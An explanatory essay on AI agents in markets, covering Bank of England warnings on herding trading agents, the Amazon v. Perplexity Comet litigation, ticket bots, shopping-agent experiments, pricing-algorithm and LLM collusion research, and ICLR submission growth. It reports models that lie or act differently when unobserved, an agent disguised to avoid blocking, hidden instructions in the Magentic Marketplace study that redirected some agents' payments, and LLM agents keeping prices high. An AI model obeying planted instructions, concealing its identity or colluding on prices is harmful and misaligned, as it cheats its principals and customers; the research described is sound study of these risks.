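Regulators now worry more about many agents doing the same thing than about one agent going wrong. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could make prices more volatile if they react in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when nobody is watching, and insisted that a human must be responsible for the models.

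Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study whether AI agents follow one another into the same trades. The project also covers possible safeguards, including market-wide circuit breakers and the kill switches described in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

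The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, examining what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Earlier that month, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that agents might also collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Regulators are themselves adopting AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, as Davis (2026) describes in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*. This may help them notice a problem sooner, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

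Limits on individual firms would do little to restrain agents that act alike. Suppose a thousand firms each give an agent a limit of $2 million, and all the agents sell at once because they use the same model and have read the same news. Every agent stays within its limit, but together they sell $2 billion, slightly more than the mutual fund's program sold in the 13 minutes before the 2010 pause. A market-wide pause would stop them, and the exchange wouldn't need to know which orders came from agents. The pause in 2010 worked because buyers with a different view of the price used the five seconds to come forward. If most traders relied on the same model, the selling might resume when the market reopened.

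## Who the buyer is when an AI agent shops

Unlike a stock exchange, which earns only a fee on each order, an online shop also makes money from what customers see before they buy. Sellers pay for sponsored listings because people compare products by eye and notice what is near the top of the page. Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 was roughly $68.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts advertising at around a tenth of the company's total revenue.

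The terms of such shops also assume that the account holder is the person who looks at the page and chooses the goods. Amazon's Conditions of Use allow personal, non-commercial use of the site and make account holders responsible for whatever happens under their accounts. People have always shopped for relatives or employers too, but they still saw the advertisements. When an AI agent shops, the principal holds the account and wants the kettle, while software from another company reads the page and picks one.

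### How Comet's assistant buys a kettle

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Amazon's lawsuit over the Assistant turned on exactly which computer does what, as Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.
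2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it on the user's computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
5. The browser carries them out, Amazon sends the next page, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers guide the shopping but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court took its clearest description of this arrangement from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group, Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity.

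Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked the Assistant. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had passed Comet off as Google Chrome, although Amazon's terms require agents to act openly.

### The lawsuit and the injunction

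Amazon had already objected to an earlier Perplexity product in November 2024. That product, "Buy with Pro", bought goods for Perplexity's subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the two companies reached a deal, and Amazon says Perplexity broke that promise. An important difference with Comet is that customers use their own accounts.

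Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), that trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is ongoing. She had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She reasoned that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from those parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there. Chesney delayed the order for a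 week to let Perplexity appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had decided the Glider case, put it on hold.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

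### "Whoever" and "access"

Congress passed the original CFAA in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers. It now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, including those that run practically every online shop. To win, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed such a computer, that it did so without authorisation, that it obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney had concentrated on authorisation, but the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on access alone.

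The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, a term that includes companies. The Assistant is a tool, "however advanced", so it cannot break the law. That left Perplexity and the customer as the only candidates.

Smith chose between them by relying on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The customer's browser enters Amazon's system. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but in Smith's view doing only that is not entering. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

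Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same thing in a private lawsuit as in a prosecution. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the law, customers who asked it to shop might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to make them criminals.

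The argument about "whoever" settles less than it appears to, because nobody was suing the Assistant and a company can break the law by using a tool. The fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly also isn't enough to show that Perplexity didn't access Amazon. A hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's system has surely accessed the bank, even though only the laptop made contact. The important difference is that Comet's users asked for the shopping and were entitled to use their own accounts. Smith left open whether Perplexity would be accessing Amazon if it had more control over the Assistant.

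### Why Facebook's earlier victory didn't decide the case

Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, a platform could withdraw a company's permission to enter even if users had willingly shared their passwords.

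In 2016, the judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even if the friend gave permission. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out both before and after Comet's release, so the comparison looks damaging to Perplexity.

Smith answered that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the cases differ technically, because Power's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. In the bank analogy, Comet's user walks in alone wearing an earpiece, but does little except follow the directions Perplexity gives from outside.

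Perplexity could point to *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) for support. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users who were browsing normally, and a district court declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers. Smith did not think that case matched either, because the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

### The shopkeeper's choice and the customer's

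Amazon's best argument is that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an intermediary, which it can't do if the intermediary hides. This argument doesn't depend on how access is defined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also pointed to security risks and to the possibility that the Assistant would pick a poor price or delivery method. The court found the evidence for these harms weak. Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security problems, according to Perplexity, and none of the expert's examples involved Amazon's site.

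Perplexity replied that customers may choose their own tools. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without Apple visiting the shop. It also argued that Amazon's approach would let any platform shut out agents regardless of what users wanted, and that Amazon disliked agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon also has an interest in the outcome because it launched its own AI agents in 2025. Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, called the ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study platforms.

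The comparison with Safari is weak because Safari doesn't choose the kettle. The comparison with delivery apps is also flawed, because a delivery app lists a restaurant's food on the app's own site and stands between the restaurant and its customers, whereas Comet's user is logged in to Amazon and pays it directly. Amazon has a better case for asking agents to identify themselves than for excluding them all. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so Perplexity has little reason to identify its agent while Amazon would probably respond by banning it.

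### What Amazon can still do

Smith stressed that the ruling created no general law of AI agents. It concerns access under the two hacking laws, on the facts in the record. Because it came at an early stage, it is a prediction about who will win rather than a final judgment. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists what the court did not decide, including whether Perplexity had authorisation and whether Amazon had lost the required $5,000. Other claims also remain possible, including claims for torts (civil wrongs) such as trespass or negligence.

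According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Contract claims can succeed after a hacking claim fails. LinkedIn couldn't use the CFAA to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

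Amazon's position is more awkward because only its customers have clearly agreed to its terms. It could close their accounts or sue them, but the damages for one order might be no more than a few dollars of lost advertising revenue, and few shops want to sue their customers. Blizzard faced a similar problem when it pursued the maker of the Glider bot.

Winning this argument could also hurt customers, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might try to use the hacking laws against them. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Such a claim looks hard to win, because *Van Buren* held that people do not break the CFAA merely by using information they may see for an improper purpose. Goldman sees no easy answer, since websites need some legal power to keep out hostile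 visitors, but people can't be expected to check whether they have permission to visit every site they use.

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI agent Meta had just launched. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

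The ruling on Comet may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a computer under Meta's control may be contacting Amazon. Cooley had warned that agents that do not go through the user's own computer would face greater legal risk. The two products do much the same job for the customer, and it would be odd if the legality of a purchase depended on where the browser was running.

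Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin observes that both this filing and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law. But the accusation could revive the argument about access if it undermines the account of the servers that Smith relied on.

eBay dealt with agents in its terms before any court had ruled on them. Since February 2026 its user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. This settles the question of wording that Amazon and Perplexity were fighting over, at least for people who accept the agreement. It is harder to enforce. eBay can see that an order came from an account, but it can't see whether somebody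 looked at the order first.

### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Ticket sellers faced this problem much earlier. A concert organiser may limit each buyer to six tickets so that more fans can go at the original price, and resellers use bots and multiple accounts to get round the limit. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company that supplied software to ticket brokers. The facts are murky, but Goldman's reading is that the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG helped them avoid blocks by passing their requests through many internet addresses. Goldman asks whether the reasoning in Perplexity's case would have left Ticketmaster with a claim only against the brokers, or whether Ticketmaster's victory suggests that Amazon should win on other grounds.

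Congress avoided the question of who the buyer is when it passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in 2016. The Act forbids getting around a security measure or other control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also forbids anyone who took part in the evasion, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. These rules apply whether a person or a bot evades the controls, so an AI agent that waits its turn and stays within the purchase limit when buying for its principal does not break the Act.

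The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with the states, made little use of it at first. It brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The penalties came to more than $31 million, but the brokers could not pay, and the FTC settled for about $3.7 million. It did not sue another broker until August 2025, when it alleged that Key Investment Group had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. Each account averaged 5.6 tickets, so it could look like an ordinary fan's. Key Investment Group denied using bots and argued that the Act did not cover its purchases.

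A month later the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, or about 95 tickets per event. Ticketmaster charges fees on both first sales and resales, so it can profit from participants its own rules are meant to keep out, as a poker site does when it collects rake from bots.

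Three rounds of enforcement in nearly nine years is very little for such a common practice. This seems to be mainly because accounts are hard to link to one buyer and the seller may gain little from linking them, and less because of how the Act is worded. The Act also doesn't help Amazon in its dispute with Perplexity, because a customer who buys one kettle exceeds no limit. A similar law for shops would have to prohibit something else, such as disguising an agent after the shop has asked agents to identify themselves.

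### Experiments with agents as buyers

Researchers can test Amazon's warning that an agent might choose badly. In 2025 a team from Microsoft and Arizona State University built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as a particular set of dishes from a restaurant, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared any offers and paid. The team scored the results by consumer welfare, the value to customers of what they got minus the price they paid.

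The best models came close to the highest possible score when the search returned only good matches. But as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400, and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned, so a longer list helped them little and gave them more chances to make mistakes.

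All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. The team then let some businesses cheat, with fake awards, invented customer numbers and hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent every payment to the cheating business when it used hidden instructions.

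In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose products in a mock shop. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, so any difference in sales had to come from those changes. All the models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. They were more likely to choose a product that the shop endorsed and less likely to choose one marked as sponsored. Page layout can evidently influence an agent's choice, and a seller who pays for a sponsored label may lose sales because of it.

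These results partly support Amazon's warning, but they don't help the company much in court. The markets were artificial, the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better. An agent made by Amazon could have the same faults. People also choose imperfectly, as when they take the first acceptable kettle, and neither experiment shows that the agents did worse than the people they would replace.

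The preference for first offers would matter more if agents became common. Businesses would then gain more by answering a few milliseconds sooner than by cutting their prices, much as trading firms pay for the speed to reach an exchange first. An agent could avoid this by collecting offers for a minute before comparing them, as in a batch auction, and someone buying a kettle wouldn't notice the delay.

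## High marketplace prices without an agreement

Sellers on Amazon were using software to set prices long before shoppers had AI agents. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling products had automated their pricing, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). A pricing program can check every rival's price and change the seller's own many times a day.

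Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices". Neither rule forbids high prices as such. If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and both keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, they break neither rule. Economists call this tacit collusion.

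Lawmakers could tolerate tacit collusion because people seemed to be bad at it. In early laboratory experiments it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, though some later experiments found more of it. Sellers who wanted high prices usually had to talk to each other, which left evidence such as e-mails or a conspirator willing to testify. Prices alone would have been poor evidence, since a rise in costs also moves everyone's prices together. It was also unclear what a court could order, because it can hardly tell a seller to ignore competitors' prices.

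### When high prices pay

Suppose two sellers of the same kettle each earn £10 a week while both charge a high price, and £5 a week when they compete. A seller who undercuts the other earns £15 for one week. The rival then responds, and both earn £5 a week from then on. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next week's profit, so that if δ is 0.9, £10 next week is worth £9 now. The two choices are worth:

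- Keeping the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)
- Undercutting: 15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price pays at least as well if 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, which means that δ must be at least 0.5. In general, if the profit is U from undercutting, C from colluding and N from competing, the condition is:

δ ≥ (U − C) / (U − N)

δ depends on how long a rival takes to respond, so faster repricing raises it. Suppose the sellers value a pound in a year's time at 40p, perhaps because a new model may have replaced the kettle by then. If a rival took a year to respond, δ would be 0.4 and undercutting would pay. If the rival responds within a month, δ is the twelfth root of 0.4, or about 0.93, and if it responds within a day, δ is about 0.997. The threshold stays at 0.5 because all three profits shrink in proportion to the length of the period.

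The threshold rises with the number of sellers. Suppose n sellers share a market equally, a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole market, and competition leaves no profit. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. If sellers respond to price cuts daily, even hundreds of them could meet it.

But the condition only shows that high prices can last once every seller expects a price cut to start a price war. It doesn't explain how sellers come to expect this or settle on a price, and human sellers usually had to meet to do both.

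### Simulated sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could manage without one. They gave each of two simulated sellers a Q-learning program, a simple kind of program that learns by trial and error. It could choose among 15 prices. For every pair of prices in the previous period, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it might charge next, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period it updated one of them:

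new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

Depending on the settings, the programs' average profits were between 70 and 90 per cent of the way from the competitive profit (0 per cent) to what a single owner of both sellers would earn (100 per cent). In a typical setting, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

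The programs might have earned high profits simply because they had learned badly. To test this, the team forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or were set to maximise only current profit, they priced almost competitively, as the theory predicts.

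The main weakness is the training time. With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when the team paired trained programs with new opponents, their score fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs adapted to their new opponents in less than a tenth of the original training time, so advance training would help, but they would still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival.

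### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect among real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany makes petrol prices public, which gave the researchers their data and lets software monitor every rival.

Nobody had published a list of stations that used the software, so the team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. A station counted as a user if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017.

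Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect business to improve. The team therefore predicted whether a station would adopt software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, which depends largely on support from headquarters. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported in a summary with the same title that the software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, as Assad and colleagues found. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent.

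This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because a program that merely predicted demand better should have helped a lone station too. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That could be punishment for the cut, although stations that are competing hard also match price cuts. The team couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's software, so it couldn't rule out that a shared supplier had pooled their data.

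### Language models that fear price wars

Agents that run on language models don't need years of training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set a price in 300 successive periods, saw both prices and its own sales, and left notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or disclose that the competitor was a machine.

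The team ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both produced prices above the competitive level. One set included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the agents that received it earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. The other included the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. A merchant choosing between these wordings would have little reason to suspect that the choice affected competition.

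To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The agents then set higher prices. The concern about price wars that agents had written in their notes was therefore at least part of the reason prices stayed high.

In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. For a product that cost 1 to supply, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Average profits were about 43 per cent on Calvano and colleagues' scale. That is much lower than their programs achieved, but the GPT-5.2 agents reached it in only 300 periods.

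Telling GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference to prices. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that less patient sellers find it harder to collude, because the agents weren't told how strongly to prefer earlier profits. In the kettle example, any weight on future profits between 0.5 and 1 is enough to sustain high prices.

When the two agents had different instructions, both still priced above the competitive level, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. An owner who experimented with the wording would therefore have a reason to make the agent more aggressive, which would lower prices somewhat.

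These markets are also much simpler than real ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most such studies have only two sellers, although theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that the studies tend to use identical or nearly identical agents. Fish and colleagues did vary the products and the instructions, but still with two sellers. On a real marketplace with twenty sellers, one impatient agent might be enough to start a price war.

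### Is it collusion?

Programs can also make high profits without threatening one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated Q-learning programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily earns more immediately, but it moves the price and leaves less profit for the others. All the programs earn more if they all trade cautiously.

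The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. Where prices contained little random noise, a large price movement revealed that somebody had traded heavily. All the programs then traded heavily for a while before becoming cautious again, much as sellers punish a price cut. In noisier markets they could not detect heavy trading, yet they often stayed cautious anyway. If a heavy trade happened to go badly, a program lowered its estimate of what such trades earn and stopped making them, so the estimate was never corrected. An estimate raised by good luck did get corrected, because the program repeated the trade. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

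Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements. The objection is fair if the word has its everyday meaning, but Calvano and colleagues use a definition common among economists, under which collusion requires rewards and punishments that keep prices high. The first mechanism fits this definition, but the second does not because its programs don't punish each other.

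In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay describe another way prices can end up high. If one seller can reprice much faster than the rest, slower sellers gain little from cutting their prices, because the fast one will respond at once. All of them can then charge more.

Customers pay too much whether pricing programs collude or show artificial stupidity, but the remedies differ. More exploration might overcome artificial stupidity, but in Calvano and colleagues' simulations it generally made collusion more profitable.

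### Posters, rents and hotel rooms

The law is clearest when people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. In 2015 David Topkins, a former executive at an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in California to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers had agreed to align the prices of certain posters, and he wrote code to make the pricing software do this. The agreement was the crime under the Sherman Act, and he agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. California's competition law and Article 101 also prohibit such agreements, whether people or programs change the prices.

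A shared pricing service is harder to judge because sellers may deal only with the software company, never with each other. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly used the data to recommend rents to their competitors, and pressed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. Calvano and colleagues' programs had access only to prices that any competitor could see, whereas RealPage allegedly used competitors' private data, more like a poker operator who can see the cards of several accounts.

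RealPage reached a settlement with the US Justice Department in November 2025. The proposed terms barred it from using competitors' private data when recommending rents and allowed it to train its models only on data at least a year old. RealPage then argued that the deal also ended several states' claims, which the states disputed (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In autumn 2026 a court refused to dismiss the case. LivCor, one of the landlords, agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. A court also approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

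Settlements don't establish whether the service was illegal. A trial in the District of Columbia might have helped answer that, but a judge cancelled its March 2027 date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Using the same software as a competitor does not by itself break US law. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The hotels could ignore the program's recommendations, and the guests who sued did not claim that the program shared confidential data among the hotels.

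California went further in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting its recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

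In the EU, silence can be enough to involve a seller in a concerted practice. In the leading case, *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system, whose operator sent them a message about limiting discounts to 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the practice, unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption.

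### Programs that learn alone

None of these rules clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices to keep their own prices high. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, and EU law lets sellers adapt intelligently to their competitors' behaviour. California's law probably doesn't apply to separately trained programs, because the sellers don't share an algorithm. Two sellers who consult the same commercial language model might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if conspiracy or coercion were also involved.

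A firm can't escape liability for an illegal agreement by blaming the program that carried it out. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is likewise responsible for a pricing program it controls. But when programs have learned on their own to keep prices high, there is no agreement to be liable for. The difficulty is similar to proving intent in spoofing, except that here even the merchants may not know what their programs have learned.

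Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact. Each merchant might buy one simply because it was profitable. Investigators would then be more likely to find evidence of intent at the company that designed the agents than among its customers.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspect program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. They could force a price cut and see how the program responded. Clark and Ershov discuss banning particular pricing rules, but that is easier when the rule is in the code. Changing a few words of a language model's instructions can change its behaviour, so investigators would need the exact model, instructions and notes the seller used.

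Regulators would also have to decide which responses to forbid. A ban on matching a competitor's price cut would deprive customers of the lower price. A limit on how often sellers can change prices would be easier to enforce, but it would have to be very strict. In the kettle example, monthly repricing still gives a weight of 0.93, far above the threshold of 0.5. Undercutting would be profitable only if the rival had to wait more than about nine months to respond, and few shops could keep their prices fixed for that long.

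## Academic submissions when a paper costs little to write

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which choose papers by peer review. Authors send in a paper by a deadline, and several volunteers from the same field read it without knowing who wrote it. An area chair then weighs their reports and recommends whether to accept the paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest of these conferences. It received 19,525 papers for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355, or 27.4 per cent. Authors withdrew 5,042, and the organisers desk-rejected 779, meaning they refused them without full review.

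ICLR doesn't charge authors to submit, and before its 2027 meeting it didn't limit how many papers one person could send. It hardly needed a limit while each paper took months of work. The planning office that accepts letters from any resident likewise relied on letters taking time to write.

### When a weak paper is worth submitting

An author can treat a submission as a bet. Let V be the value of an acceptance, measured in the hours of work the author would give for it. Let c be the hours the paper takes and p the chance of acceptance. Submitting pays if pV is greater than c, which means:

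p > c / V

If an acceptance is worth 1,000 hours of work to an author and the paper takes 300, writing it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 30 per cent. Most authors have some idea how good their work is, so someone with a thin result would usually have dropped it or improved it. If AI tools cut the work to 10 hours, the chance only has to be above 1 per cent. Reviewers disagree so often that almost any paper that looks competent probably has a better chance than that.

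Resubmitting a rejected paper has always taken little effort. A paper with a 5 per cent chance at each conference has an 18.5 per cent chance of getting into at least one of four. But authors had a limited number of old papers to resubmit, and AI can make producing a new paper nearly as easy as resubmitting an old one.

This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. In 2026, ICLR collected about 3.9 reviews for every paper submitted. If a review takes five hours, each paper uses nearly 20 hours of other people's time. That adds little to 300 hours of writing, but it is nearly twice the time spent by an author who wrote the paper in 10 hours.

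The effort of writing a paper was also a crude filter. It kept out people who had good ideas but little time, or who found it hard to write in English. Some of the extra papers are therefore worth having.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

ICLR grew quickly long before AI could help much with writing. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 67 submissions in 2013 and 1,013 in 2018, and ICLR's fact sheet gives 11,603 for 2025. The 2027 total is less certain because it comes from a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, not from ICLR. The post, which the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) shared as a screenshot, put the total at 55,972, more than in all previous years combined.

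| Conference year | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67 | – |
| 2018 | 1,013 | 72% |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 42% |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 68% |
| 2027 (reported) | 55,972 | 187% |

ICLR's reported submission total for 2027 is twice the roughly 28,000 it would have received if submissions had kept growing by 42 per cent a year.

Attributing the whole difference to AI would be wrong. Authors may have resubmitted many of the 13,450 papers that were rejected or withdrawn at ICLR in 2026. Submissions also doubled between 2017 and 2018, when no program could write a plausible paper, so a sudden jump does not prove that AI was the cause.

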